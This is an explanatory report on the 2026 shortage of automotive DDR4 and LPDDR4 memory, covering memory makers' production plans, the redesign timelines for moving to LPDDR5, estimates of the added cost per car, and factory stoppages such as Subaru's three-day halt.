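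### Why memory makers retire a generation

Memory makers usually retire a generation after its biggest customers have moved on. Phone makers bought far more LPDDR4 than carmakers did. As phone makers switch to LPDDR5, memory makers have to maintain LPDDR4 as a separate product, with its own testing and stock, for fewer and smaller buyers. Older memory also tends to come from older manufacturing processes that yield fewer gigabytes per wafer, and memory makers can often use the same equipment for something that earns more. Samsung may upgrade its LPDDR4 production lines to LPDDR5, according to Notebookcheck's *Samsung to shutter LPDDR4 memory production by the end of 2026*. DIGITIMES's *Samsung reportedly signals exit from LPDDR4 market* describes an industry-wide shift toward LPDDR5 and server memory.

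But high prices can persuade makers to keep producing older memory for longer, as they did with DDR4 in 2025. That spring, SK Hynix told suppliers it would stop making DDR4 by the second quarter of 2026, according to Han and Chen, in *SK Hynix to end DDR4 production by 2Q26, sparks supply crunch*. By July, all three large makers were due to end shipments between late 2025 and early 2026, as TrendForce's *DDR4 Exit Timeline Unfolds for Top Memory Makers* (2025) reported. In August, however, Samsung decided to keep one type of DDR4 in production until the end of 2026. SemiMedia's *Samsung delays DDR4 1z phase-out to 2026 amid surging demand* (2025) linked the decision to delays in certifying Samsung's HBM. A month later, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Delay Phase-out to 2026* (2025) reported that both South Korean companies would extend production, and called DDR4 an "unexpected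 cash cow."

The postponements suggest that memory makers will keep producing an old product as long as it is profitable, and Micron's automotive and embedded unit was very profitable by September 2026.

Memory makers were also moving older flash production lines to more profitable products. The Investor cites a TrendForce forecast that contract prices for single-level-cell NAND, a durable type of flash used in control units and driver assistance, would rise by 120 to 170 percent in the second half of 2026.

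### What the three makers have announced

Memory makers treat automotive DDR4 and LPDDR4 differently from the versions for phones and computers, but news reports about the end of production often don't distinguish between them. The table shows the status of each, mainly from Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (August 2026), along with the earlier plans from 2025.

| Maker | Memory for phones, computers and servers | Automotive memory |
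|---|---|---|
| Samsung | DDR4: planned end moved from 2025 to the end of 2026. LPDDR4: no new orders since April 2026, production due to end in 2026 | DDR4 and LPDDR4 reportedly until the first quarter of 2027, possibly longer |
| SK Hynix | DDR4: planned end moved from the second quarter of 2026 to the end of the year | No announced commitment beyond 2026 |
| Micron | DDR4 and LPDDR4: end-of-life notices in 2025, production to wind down in 2026 | Continuing, with more DDR4 and LPDDR4 from a factory in Virginia |

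The reports about Samsung are the easiest to misread because the company may keep making LPDDR4 for cars after it stops making it for phones. In April 2026 SemiMedia's *Samsung to phase out LPDDR4/4X, shifts focus to LPDDR5 and advanced DRAM* (2026) reported that Samsung had taken its final orders and would only complete confirmed ones. In May SamMobile (2026) found a notice on Samsung's website that LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X had been discontinued, and took it as confirmation. Notebookcheck warned that anyone using LPDDR4 would have to move to the newer standard. Counterpoint Research applies the April cutoff only to the version for phones and says the automotive and industrial version reportedly has about another quarter of production after 2026.

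In June 2025 Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said the company had sent end-of-life notices to computer and data-center customers but would continue to supply long-term customers in the car, industrial and networking businesses, TrendForce reported. In May 2026 Micron started making DRAM with a newer process, 1α (1-alpha), at its factory in Manassas, Virginia. Micron (2026) says the investment of more than $2 billion will quadruple the site's supply of DDR4 wafers, and it expects the first qualified output by the end of the year.

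Carmakers got some relief in 2026, mostly from Micron. Counterpoint Research describes it as the only supplier that has publicly committed to continuing DDR4 and LPDDR4 production. Samsung has reportedly extended production but has not publicly committed to doing so, and SK Hynix's announced DDR4 production runs only to the end of December.

### The 2028 deadline

Carmakers planned to keep using older memory after the end of 2027, when Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expected its production for cars to end. According to their December 2025 forecast, all ten of the most common cockpit designs of 2028 and eight of the ten most common driver-assistance designs will use older memory. Most of the cars planned for production that year depend on it.

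The forecast describes the plans carmakers had in late 2025. They have had a year to change them, so the actual 2028 numbers may be lower. In August Counterpoint Research wrote that the limited supply of older memory and the needs of newer automated driving systems were forcing carmakers to move to LPDDR5.

Micron's investment suggests that S&P's supply forecast is too pessimistic. Micron would have little reason to spend $2 billion on a factory that reaches qualified output at the end of 2026 if it planned to stop making the chips a year later. It describes them as "long-lifecycle" memory, and Counterpoint Research found in August that no supplier had given a firm date for ending production. A complete end to automotive DDR4 and LPDDR4 in 2028 now seems unlikely.

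Whether there will be enough for everyone is much less certain. Samsung had 40 percent of the automotive memory market in 2025 and Micron 36 percent, according to S&P Global Mobility figures in The Investor. If those shares also held for older DRAM, Micron would have to supply 2.1 times as much as it does now to replace Samsung, and 2.8 times as much to serve the whole market alone. Quadrupling production at Manassas may not be enough, even though it exceeds both multiples, because Micron has not said how much of its older automotive memory comes from that site, and the factory also serves defense, aerospace, industrial, networking and medical customers. The market shares also include flash memory, so these multiples are only rough estimates.

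If Samsung stops at the end of March 2027, its customers will lose their source nine months earlier than S&P's estimate implied. Micron's chips from the new process will need approval before suppliers can put them in existing units, so cars probably will not contain many of them until some way into 2027. Suppliers that buy from Samsung may have to rely on stockpiled chips in the meantime. They would then depend heavily on one maker, which could set its price with little competition.

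### Can the industry redesign its computers in two years?

Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S wrote that the industry had two years to move its designs to LPDDR5, and that this was enough time if processor makers, direct suppliers and carmakers all acted quickly. The example below uses the 2023 cockpit system to show how that time would be spent. Its durations are assumptions, not any company's schedule.

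The easier case is a processor that accepts both LPDDR4 and LPDDR5, as some do. The supplier can keep the processor and most of the software, and the work goes as follows:

1. Engineers design a new board, with different power supplies and more precise connections to the memory, and have the first samples made. This takes five months.
2. They get the samples to start reliably and find memory settings that work across the full temperature range, which takes three months.
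3. The supplier tests complete units for five months. It cannot speed up an endurance test much, and if a unit fails, it has to correct the design and start that test again.
4. The carmaker installs the units in test cars, checks that they work with the displays, cameras and other computers, and approves the part. This takes four months.
5. The supplier changes over its production line in one more month.

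The total is 18 months. Two years would be enough, with some time left for a failed test.

If the processor works only with LPDDR4, the supplier also has to replace the processor, and software becomes the largest task. The start-up code, operating system, graphics and security functions depend on the processor, so engineers have to adapt and retest them. If that adds a year, the project takes 30 months. Even a carmaker that began in January 2026, right after S&P's forecast, would not have the new unit in its cars until July 2028. Driver assistance could take longer, because engineers must also show that the system still recognizes people and vehicles correctly on the new processor.

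Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a new board but an optimistic one for a new processor. The estimate also assumes that work began immediately. A company that starts in December 2026 has about 13 months until the end of 2027, which is too short even for a new board. And since the most common designs all need the same change at about the same time, direct suppliers may not have enough engineers and test equipment to work on them all at once.

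S&P Global's later guidance suggests a slower change. In February 2026 it told car dealers to expect "redesign pressure" from 2028 to 2031, which fits a gradual replacement of older designs better than an industry-wide switch completed by the end of 2027.

In early June, groups representing carmakers, retailers and electronics companies wrote to the US Treasury and Commerce departments about the memory shortage, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). According to IBS Electronics, requests from industries outside AI include faster validation of regulated products whose hardware or software has to change because of the shortage. Faster paperwork could save some weeks but would not shorten a 1,000-hour test.

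Whether a redesign is worthwhile depends partly on how many cars are left to build. Suppose redesigning the 2023 cockpit costs $30 million and the new unit is ready at the start of 2028. If the carmaker still plans to build 300,000 of the cars, the redesign costs $100 per car. If production were due to end in 2028 instead of 2030, only 100,000 cars would remain, and the redesign would cost $300 per car. The supplier would then probably do better to buy a year's worth of LPDDR4 in advance, if it could find that much.

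Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S say that stockpiles only delay the effects of the shortage. A delay is enough for a model with one year of production left. S&P Global says many of the exposed systems are due to remain in production through 2027 or 2028, so stockpiling could be enough for many of them. Models that carmakers intend to build into the 2030s are harder to supply from stockpiles, and they also leave more cars on the road that need spare parts. If 2 percent of the 800,000 cars in the example eventually need a new cockpit unit, the supplier has to find memory for another 16,000 units. It could offer the redesigned unit as a replacement, but only if that unit works with the older car's wiring, displays and software.

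### Which carmakers are less exposed

Carmakers that moved early to processors using LPDDR5 have already done most of this work. S&P Global finds them less exposed because their designs use the type of memory in which memory makers are investing. Some of these carmakers still use a great deal of memory. Counterpoint Research lists XPeng's Turing, Nio's NX9031 and Li Auto's M100 as Chinese automated-driving processors that work with LPDDR5X, and lists the memory of the Turing and the M100 as 4 × 16 gigabytes.

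Traditional carmakers' cockpits need less DRAM, though the amount varies widely between models. Analysts cited by The Investor estimate that the infotainment system of Mercedes-Benz's MB.OS platform uses 4 to 12 gigabytes and the cockpit of BMW's new iX3 uses 16 to 24.

A carmaker with modern processors can therefore be hurt more by high prices even though it is safer from the end of older memory production. If LPDDR4 and LPDDR5X both go up by $5 per gigabyte, a car with 8 gigabytes of LPDDR4 costs $40 more to build, and a car with 64 gigabytes of LPDDR5X costs $320 more. In 2028, though, the maker of the first car may have trouble finding its chips at all. This helps reconcile S&P's finding with the UBS list from January, which put Tesla and Rivian among the most exposed carmakers. UBS was looking mainly at the near term, when the amount of memory in each car matters more than its generation.

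Moving to LPDDR5 also brings carmakers into more direct competition with data centers, since AI servers use low-power DRAM too. Counterpoint Research says AI customers have first claim on the output of the newest manufacturing processes, which are the ones carmakers are moving to. Micron, for example, is preparing automotive LPDDR5 on its 1γ (1-gamma) process, TrendForce reported, and it uses the same process for server memory. S&P Global says LPDDR5 and LPDDR6 are "not immune" to competition from data centers.

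Staying with LPDDR4 might have an advantage for a few years. Micron intends its Virginia factory for customers that need long-lasting supply, so a carmaker buying from it would compete mostly with defense and industrial companies instead of Nvidia. But Micron can still raise the price of LPDDR4 if other products become more profitable, and a carmaker has few other suppliers to turn to if the factory falls behind schedule. LPDDR5 is the better choice for a car that will be produced into the 2030s, since three large makers offer it in automotive grade and are adding capacity for it.

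Moving to LPDDR5 will not end the mismatch between how long carmakers build a model and how long each generation of memory stays in wide use. SK Hynix showed an automotive version of the next generation, LPDDR6, in March 2026. A carmaker that chooses an LPDDR5 processor now for a model that goes on sale in 2029 may still be building that model in 2036, when phone makers will probably have stopped using LPDDR5.

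## What dearer memory adds to the cost of a car

Before the shortage, DRAM was a minor part of the cost of a car. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S put the 2025 average at about $24 for the smallest class of car and at more than $150 for premium cars with advanced cockpits and automated driving. The UBS range of $25 to $150 comes from S&P Global Mobility, as IBS Electronics notes, so it is not independent confirmation.

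The 70 to 100 percent rise in memory prices that S&P forecast in December would have added $17 to $24 to the cost of a small car and $105 to $150 to that of a premium one. S&P's analysts thought carmakers could cope with the increase, since American tariffs had already cost them more.

A year later, estimates of the added cost ranged from about $300 for an average car to more than $3,000 for the best-equipped cars in China. Memory prices had risen more than S&P expected, and many of these estimates also include the cost of other items, such as circuit boards or lithium.

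### How much automotive memory prices rose

Automotive LPDDR4 cost about 70 percent more in January 2026 than in January 2025, according to a May article from S&P Global. The sentence giving this figure begins "Since December", so it is easy to misread the increase as having happened in one month. The figure does not show how much of the annual rise came in that last month. In April, S&P Global had reported the same annual rise for DDR4 and LPDDR4 together and expected another significant increase by early 2027.

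Other reports from early 2026 give much larger increases. UBS found automotive memory prices had risen about 180 percent in three months, with DDR4 up more than 150 percent and DDR5 up as much as 300 percent, according to GMT8 Press' *Rising Raw Material Costs Prompt Automakers To Cut Internal Costs*. All About Industries attributes the same 150 and 300 percent figures to TrendForce, but measures the increases from September 2025. The two reports probably rely on the same data.

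Spot prices rose even faster. In February the Chinese news service Internet Info Agency (2026) put spot prices for automotive DDR4 and DDR5 at 8 to 16 times their 2024 average. Most car memory is sold under contract, so few buyers paid such prices for everything they needed, but even small spot purchases can raise a buyer's average price a great deal. Suppose a direct supplier buys 90 percent of its memory under contracts whose prices have risen 70 percent, and the other 10 percent on the spot market at eight times the old price. Its memory bill is then 2.33 times the old one (0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 8), a rise of 133 percent, which is nearly twice the rise in contract prices.

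Contract prices kept rising after that. The margins of Micron's automotive and embedded unit suggest that its prices more than tripled between autumn 2025 and September 2026. If DRAM costs three times as much as in 2025, the increase adds about $48 to the cost of S&P's small car and $300 to the cost of its premium car, twice the top of the December forecast.

These amounts exclude flash memory, which also became more expensive. All About Industries cites a Chinese business newspaper's report that the price of an 8-gigabyte Samsung flash chip used in infotainment systems had risen from about $50 to $100 since the beginning of the year.

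### What the estimates per car include

The research firm Mobility Global expects competition for chips to add about $300 to the cost of an average new vehicle in 2027. *AI Memory Chip Shortage Could Drive Up Car Prices in 2027* (Quintet, 2026) takes the figure from the Wall Street Journal. The estimate may still change, because the firm had already found that negotiations for 2027 were pushing costs above what it had expected only weeks before. *AI data centers will add an average of $300 to the cost* (Warwick, 2026) reports the same estimate.

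Most other estimates are for China, where cars tend to carry more electronics. GMT8 Press reports a figure from the bank HSBC for memory alone, and EVMagz reports one from UBS that also covers raw materials. In November Yicai Global published a later range from the two banks, along with Bosch's estimates for 2027. The first two rows of the table come from applying S&P's forecast to its 2025 values.

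| Source and date | Type of car | Added cost per car | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, December 2025 | Smallest class | $17–24 | DRAM |
| S&P, December 2025 | Premium | $105–150 | DRAM |
| Internet Info Agency, February 2026 | Mainstream to high-end, China | 800–3,000 yuan ($115–430) | DRAM and flash |
| HSBC, March 2026 | Electric, China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($140–430) | Memory |
| UBS, early 2026 | Mid-sized smart electric, China | 4,000–7,000 yuan ($575–1,000) | Memory and raw materials |
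| HSBC and UBS, November 2026 | Mid-sized smart electric, China | 6,000–14,000 yuan ($900–2,100) | Semiconductors, lithium and other metals |
| Bosch, for 2027 | Combustion engine, basic driver assistance, China | 2,000–3,000 yuan ($300–450) | Memory, circuit boards, capacitors |
| Bosch, for 2027 | Electric, some advanced driver assistance, China | 4,000–8,000 yuan ($600–1,200) | Memory, circuit boards, capacitors |
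| Bosch, for 2027 | Latest Qualcomm cockpit processor and advanced driver assistance, China | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,500–3,000) | Memory, circuit boards, capacitors |
| Bosch, for 2027 | Highest specification, China | 20,000–25,000 yuan ($3,000–3,750) | Memory, circuit boards, capacitors |
| Mobility Global, for 2027 | Average new vehicle | $300 | Chips |

Mobility Global's $300 is plausible as an average. In a report that Micron commissioned in 2023, S&P forecast that the market for car memory and storage would reach $11.6 billion by 2026. Micron expected sales of just over 97 million cars in 2025, so the forecast comes to about $120 of DRAM and flash per car. Prices would have to reach 3.5 times the level assumed in the forecast to add $300, which is close to the increase implied by Micron's margins. This check is rough because the forecast assumed amounts of memory that carmakers may never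 have installed.

The increase also varies widely between cars. Huayuan Securities, a Chinese broker, put the cost of the memory in Chinese-built cars at more than $70 in November 2025 and in Japanese cars at about $30, according to Carscoops' *GM Now Expects New Car Prices To Rise This Year*. Memory that cost $30 would have to rise to eleven times that price to add $300 to the cost of a car. The increase for a typical Japanese car should therefore be well below Mobility Global's average.

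Bosch's estimates are much higher than anyone else's. Its lowest bracket, for a combustion car with a simple cockpit, starts at Mobility Global's average. Circuit boards and capacitors account for some of the gap, though Bosch did not itemize them. The top bracket is harder to explain. In January, according to Internet Info Agency, Barclays described an extreme case in which the cost of the DRAM in a premium electric car rose from $200 to $1,200. For memory alone to add $3,000 to the cost of that car, memory prices would have to reach 16 times their original level, the top of the spot range. The best-equipped Chinese cars may contain more memory than Barclays assumed. Bosch also has a commercial interest in high estimates, since it is negotiating with carmakers over who pays.

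Reports about Nio don't consistently separate the cost of memory from other costs. Gasgoo's *Soaring Chip Costs Force Another Automaker to Raise Prices* reports that Nio's founder, William Li, expected rising memory prices to add 3,000 to 5,000 yuan to the cost of a high-end electric car. ChinaEVHome's *BYD Raises Prices 21.2% on Surging Memory Costs* (2026) gives the same range for memory and other raw materials combined. In March, Internet Info Agency repeated the range but put the total at nearly 10,000 yuan. These figures are consistent if memory and the other materials each added 3,000 to 5,000 yuan, which is probably what Li meant. By late May, Li put the increase at more than 10,000 yuan, now including nickel, cobalt and lithium, according to SMM's *NIO CEO Li Bin* (2026).

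Higher lithium prices alone can add as much to the cost of a car as higher memory prices. Gasgoo's *An AI-Triggered Vehicle Price Storm Is Coming* reports that the price of battery-grade lithium carbonate more than doubled between early 2025 and March 2026, from about 75,000 to 155,000 yuan per ton. A 50-kilowatt-hour battery needs roughly 30 kilograms of it, so the increase adds about 2,400 yuan per car, near the top of HSBC's range for memory. The analysts Gasgoo cites estimate that each 10,000-yuan rise in the price per ton adds 3,000 to 5,000 yuan per car, about ten times what this calculation gives. For that to be true, one car would need 300 to 500 kilograms of lithium carbonate, about the weight of the whole battery.

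Another range, $880 to $1,470 per car, is attributed to the trade publication EE Times. These amounts equal about 6,000 and 10,000 yuan at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, so the range probably began as a Chinese estimate. Chinese estimates of that size generally include metals or other components. If the range refers to memory alone, it could only apply to a car with a lot of memory. Barclays's premium car, with $200 of DRAM, would reach the range if prices rose to between five and eight times their old level. For S&P's small car to reach it, prices would have to rise more than 37-fold.

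Mistaking flash for DRAM can inflate such estimates further. The 2023 forecast that the average car would hold 278 gigabytes by 2026 includes both, according to Micron's article, and most of a car's capacity is normally flash. Pricing all 278 gigabytes as DRAM, at the $14 per gigabyte that server DRAM cost in early 2026, would give an inflated total of nearly $3,900.

Edward Wilford, an analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, says in Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* that the memory in a car now costs $100 to $300 in total, compared with $50 to $100 five years ago. Part of that increase comes from cars having more memory. He also gives an increase of $2,000 to $3,000 per vehicle, but that figure covers components and semiconductors in general, as well as the supplier's markup.

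### What GM, Ford and Bosch have reported

General Motors has published a cost forecast that includes memory, but has not given a separate figure for memory. In January it expected DRAM, exchange rates and higher prices for metals such as copper and aluminum to add $1 billion to $1.5 billion to its 2026 costs, Noble reported. In late April it raised the upper limit to $2 billion. Bloomberg's *GM Warns ‘Across the Board’ Inflation to Put a Damper on Profit* (2026) linked the increase to the war in Iran and quoted Paul Jacobson, GM's chief financial officer, on aluminum, steel, transportation and logistics.

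In July, Jacobson said GM "continued" to expect the higher figure of $1.5 billion to $2 billion for commodities, logistics and DRAM, according to the transcript in Benzinga's *General Motors Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026). Several news sites treated the figure as new, and *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* (Morales, 2026) reported it under a headline about "vast cost increases." GM did raise its profit forecast that month, to between $14 billion and $16 billion, partly because the outlook for commodities had improved slightly.

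GM had incurred about $600 million of the cost by the end of June. Jacobson expected more in the second half, but also said that a recent easing in commodity prices should start to help in the fourth quarter. GM's combined cost could therefore fall in 2027 even if its memory costs rise.

A carmaker that builds 3 million vehicles and pays $100 more for the memory in each spends an extra $300 million. If GM's increase were that large, it would make up 15 to 20 percent of the company's forecast for commodities, logistics and DRAM. GM expects tariffs, which it counts separately, to cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion in 2026, more than those three items together. This supports S&P's view that a large carmaker can absorb the cost of memory.

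Ford's figure also combines memory with other costs. Sherry House told investors in February that DRAM and rising commodity prices would together add about $1 billion to costs in 2026, according to Noble. Ford expected to offset this with savings on materials and warranty repairs.

Bosch is the only one of these companies to give a figure for memory alone. At the November conference, Wu Yongqiao said that higher DDR memory prices had added about €2 billion to the group's costs worldwide, Yicai Global reported. Wu expected the added cost to the Chinese business to reach several billion yuan. Some of the €2 billion may come from Bosch's household appliances and power tools rather than from cars. Spread over the 97 million cars that Micron expected the industry to sell in 2025, the full amount comes to about €21 per car, counting cars that contain no Bosch electronics.

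### How suppliers and carmakers divide the cost

UBS expected carmakers to pay about 80 percent of the extra cost and their suppliers the other 20 percent, CBT News reported. If Bosch's €2 billion cost were all for cars and its customers agreed to that split, they would pay €1.6 billion and Bosch would pay €400 million.

Dearer memory can hurt a direct supplier more than the carmaker, even when the supplier bears less of the increase. Suppose a supplier makes a $30 profit on a cockpit system it sells for $600. If the memory inside costs $150 more and the carmaker agrees to pay $120 of that, the remaining $30 wipes out the supplier's profit. The carmaker has to absorb $120 on a car that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

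UBS's split was a forecast, and the outcome depends on each contract. Many carmakers demand lower prices from their suppliers every year, and they were still doing so in 2026, according to Gasgoo. One supplier complained that chip makers were asking for increases while its customers wanted cuts, leaving margins "squeezed to the thickness of paper." It had begun to quote higher prices for new orders, which it said would have been unthinkable in recent years. Suppliers are therefore likely to bear more of the cost on existing contracts than on new ones. Visteon told investors in February that it was looking to its customers to cover the increase.

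Chinese carmakers have less room to absorb their share of the added cost. Yicai Global reports that vehicle manufacturing in China earned a profit margin of only 1.5 percent in the first half of 2026, the lowest for that period in a decade. The margin for the whole car industry was 3.3 percent over the first three quarters. The average electric or hybrid car sold for 154,000 yuan in October. At a 1.5 percent margin, the carmaker would earn at most about 2,300 yuan on a car at that price, and less after the dealer's share and taxes. An extra 3,000 yuan for memory, the top of HSBC's range, would turn that profit into a loss unless the carmaker saved money elsewhere or charged more.

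An executive at a leading Chinese carmaker made a similar calculation for Yicai Global. If the average car costs 5,000 yuan more to build, the annual costs of a company that sells 300,000 cars a year rise by 1.5 billion yuan.

### Have buyers paid more?

BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, passed on some of the cost by raising the price of God's Eye B, an optional driver-assistance package with a laser sensor. The price rose from 9,900 to 12,000 yuan on May 1, 2026, according to Tarantas News' *Rising DRAM Costs Make ADAS Upgrades Pricier in 2026*. BYD blamed the worldwide rise in memory prices for the increase of 2,100 yuan (about $310), or 21.2 percent. That amount is within HSBC's range for the added cost of memory in a whole car.

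Raising the price of an option lets BYD keep the car's advertised price the same. ChinaEVHome reports that 45 percent of buyers of one new model, the Song Ultra EV, chose the package before the increase. If the same share kept choosing it, BYD would collect an average of 945 yuan more per car. The other 55 percent would pay nothing extra, although their cars also contain memory, so BYD would have to cover that cost from the rest of its business.

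A few Chinese brands raised the price of the car itself. By March Exeed, Chery's premium brand, had added 5,000 yuan to the price of its high-end ET5, and observers expected Zeekr to raise the price of its new 007 GT by 5,000 to 8,000 yuan, Internet Info Agency reported. Lu Fang, the chairman of Voyah, said a general price increase was highly likely if the pressure continued. But in March Li said Nio could still absorb the extra cost and had no plans to change its prices.

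If HSBC's estimate is right, memory alone cannot explain these increases. They also did not spread to the whole market. TrendForce found that many electric and hybrid models were becoming more expensive in the spring while dealers offered deeper discounts on combustion cars, whose sales fell 37 percent in April from a year earlier. Even among electric and hybrid cars, the average price in October was 16 percent lower than in 2023, according to Yicai Global. Part of that drop may reflect a shift toward smaller cars, but weak demand clearly limited what carmakers could charge.

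Higher memory costs had a small effect on car prices in North America in 2026. Carscoops reported in July that GM expected its average price there to rise 0.3 percent, partly because of chip costs. On the earnings call, Jacobson put the increase at around 0.5 percent. Higher prices brought GM an extra $600 million in the first half, about as much as commodities cost it. But Jacobson linked the gain to price increases GM made in 2025 for the 2026 model year, before most of the rise in memory prices.

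Patrick Manzi, chief economist of the National Automobile Dealers Association, told Consumer Reports that electronics were contributing to higher car prices, but that he didn't have exact numbers. He also said that Americans were paying slightly less for new cars, adjusted for inflation, than at the peak in 2022.

Sticker prices could also understate any increase in 2027. As Quintet points out, a carmaker can reduce its incentives instead of raising the list price. If it cuts a $1,000 rebate to $700, the buyer pays all of Mobility Global's $300 while the sticker price stays the same.

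## Effects on factories and on which cars are built

Higher memory prices reduce what a carmaker earns on each car, but a missing memory chip can keep it from finishing the car. The clearest chip stoppage of 2026 was at Subaru, which closed its only American factory for three days in the fall because it lacked certain semiconductors. It is unclear whether those were memory chips. Other carmakers mostly paid higher prices and kept building cars.

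### How one missing chip stops an assembly line

A large car factory finishes roughly one car a minute, and workers install the parts in a fixed order. Direct suppliers often deliver a cockpit system only hours before it goes into the dashboard, so the factory keeps few in stock. Without one, the factory cannot complete the car's final electronic checks. In the United States, the automaker also cannot sell the car, because since 2018 new cars have had to show the driver a rear-view camera image, usually on the center screen.

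The carmaker can switch to a model that uses a different unit, build cars without the unit and park them until it arrives, or stop the line. Parked cars tie up money and space, and workers later have to reopen each dashboard to install the unit.

A supplier's stock of chips delays factory stoppages. Suppose a supplier has four weeks' worth of memory and starts receiving only 80 percent of what it uses. Its stock shrinks by a fifth of a week's supply each week, so the factory it supplies runs normally for 20 weeks. After that, the factory has enough units for four days of production out of five. A shortage that began in spring may therefore not stop a factory until fall, and then only for single days instead of weeks.

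Paying more can prevent the stoppage if someone else has usable chips and will sell them. Suppose the supplier lacks 10,000 memory chips that normally cost $40 each, and a distributor offers them at $400 each. Buying them costs an extra $3.6 million, or $360 per car, which is usually much less than the carmaker would lose by not building 10,000 cars. But if nobody has spare chips of the approved type, a memory maker needs months to produce more. Until then, a carmaker that offers more can only get chips meant for another carmaker, whose factory stops instead.

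Higher chip prices make some cars not worth building. A carmaker can absorb an extra $360 on a pickup truck that earns thousands of dollars, but may not be able to on a small car. Christian Grimmelt of the consulting firm AlixPartners said there was a limit to what carmakers could pay for chips, according to 财联社's *抢不过”AI数据中心！车企“缺芯危机”再度浮现？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report from December. Buyers for data centers were willing to pay up to ten times the normal price.

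### Subaru's three days

The Journal reported that the shortage reached Subaru in late October. The company said a lack of certain semiconductors had forced it to stop its factory in Lafayette, Indiana, for three days in October and November. The factory builds the Forester SUV and other models. 观察者网's *AI数据中心挤占产能，全球车企再临缺芯风险* (2026), a second Chinese account, gives the same length and cause for the stoppage. Neither account gives the exact days or the number of cars lost.

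Three days without production would mean roughly 4,500 fewer cars, based on an earlier stoppage at the same factory. In April 2021, Subaru expected to lose 15,000 vehicles there in ten workdays, or 1,500 a day, according to MarkLines' *Subaru suspends production at Lafayette plant amid semiconductor shortage*. The factory may be running faster or slower now, and Subaru could recover some of the loss with overtime.

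The loss was small for Subaru. It expected to sell 940,000 cars worldwide in the year to March 2027, according to its *Latest Results and Forecast* (2026), so 4,500 cars would be about half a percent of its annual sales. dpa-AFX's *Subaru H1 Results Climb On Forex Impact, Improved Price Mix* (2026) reported that the company confirmed its outlook for the year on November 10, after the stoppage had begun.

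The missing part could plausibly have been memory. The Journal's report described DRAM as the scarcest type of chip for carmakers, and Quintet mentioned the stoppage in an article about memory. But Subaru's phrase, "certain semiconductors," could refer to almost any chip, and other chips were also scarce. On November 12, Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reported that Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed" as suppliers moved manufacturing capacity to products for AI data centers. Nexperia makes simple chips for functions such as power windows and windshield wipers, not DRAM.

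Haviv Ilan, the chief executive of Texas Instruments, had also warned during the summer that automotive customers had let their chip stocks fall too low to cope with even a slight recovery in demand. Texas Instruments mainly sells analog chips and microcontrollers. The AI boom may therefore have indirectly caused Subaru's stoppage through a shortage of chips other than memory.

### Other stoppages and what carmakers said

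Carmakers lost more production to other causes. The table lists the main stoppages that could be mistaken for effects of the memory shortage. The Subaru figure is the estimate above.

| When | Carmaker | Lost production | Cause | Memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2025 | Honda | Slowdowns at its factories | Dispute over Nexperia | No |
| From late 2025 | Ford, F-Series trucks | Tens of thousands of vehicles | Fire at an aluminum supplier | No |
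| September 24–29, 2026 | Ford, Dearborn | Nearly a week of F-150 production | Unidentified supply problem | Unknown |
| October and November 2026 | Subaru, Lafayette | Three days, perhaps 4,500 cars | "Certain semiconductors" | Unknown |

Honda slowed production because a trade dispute between the Netherlands and China had interrupted Nexperia's deliveries, as CarPro's *Do We Have Another Chip Shortage Coming?* (2025) reported when the slowdowns began.

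Ford's stoppage in September is harder to classify because Reuters could not find out what caused it. Ford canceled all shifts at its Dearborn factory for nearly a week, according to a company memo cited in *Ford F-150 Truck Production Down Nearly A Week at Michigan Plant* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. It also canceled some shifts in Kansas City because of the same problem. A person familiar with the matter said the cause was unrelated to the aluminum shortage.

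Meanwhile, Ford increased production at its Kentucky Truck Plant, which builds larger trucks. It may have done this because the missing part was specific to the F-150, or because it was moving a scarce shared part to more profitable vehicles, so the increase does not help identify the part. Nothing else in the report suggests that it was a memory chip.

European carmakers reported no lost production in July. Volkswagen said its supply chains for memory chips were intact, according to Carscoops' *AI Is Eating All The Chips Your Next Car Needs*. Joachim Kahmann, who oversees electronics purchasing at Stellantis, said shortages had not yet forced the company to adjust production. BMW had not changed production either and saw no sign of supply problems, but it buys its memory indirectly and relies on its suppliers to warn it of any. Renault expected the industry to adapt through investment and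 added capacity.

These statements predate the fall, when suppliers' stocks were shrinking. In December, the Journal reported that the shortage had not yet caused widespread stoppages, although carmakers and chip companies said memory was extremely difficult to secure. Tim Ingle, Toyota's finance chief for North America, said everyone was working as hard as possible to get chips.

### How the early forecasts have held up

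S&P's forecast fits this record better than UBS's. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S of S&P expected no loss of world car production apart from isolated disruption. Even if a lack of memory caused Subaru's stoppage, 4,500 cars are about one in 20,000 of those the industry sells in a year. UBS had warned of disruption from the second quarter and considered Tesla and Rivian the most exposed carmakers. Subaru's stoppage came two quarters later, and press accounts of the UBS report had not singled out the company.

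Memory prices rose more than S&P's analysts expected. The shortage has so far stopped less production than the Nexperia crisis, although S&P's webinar announcement had suggested it could be more disruptive.

High prices probably helped keep factories open, because they persuaded other buyers to give up memory. Ford, Honda and other carmakers spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 to keep parts arriving, 财联社 reported. At Denso, Japan's largest maker of car parts, revenue rose in the six months to September but profits fell, partly because memory cost more, according to *Denso sees profits hit by memory costs, seeks price pass-through* (Chiang, 2026). Denso's problem was therefore more likely the price of chips than a failure to get them, although prices or exchange rates can raise a company's revenue without it selling more parts.

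This conclusion is still provisional. Carmakers rarely announce that they have slowed a production line or swapped one model for another, so small losses could be missing from the record. Demand was also weak in several markets. A carmaker that planned to build 100,000 cars, had memory for 95,000 and could sell only 90,000 would show no loss from the shortage.

Subaru's missing chips matter more for judging S&P's forecast than the number of cars affected suggests. If the chips were an older type of DRAM that Subaru's suppliers could not get even at the going price, S&P was wrong about availability, at least for one buyer. The shortage would not contradict the forecast if the suppliers had refused to pay that price or ordered too late.

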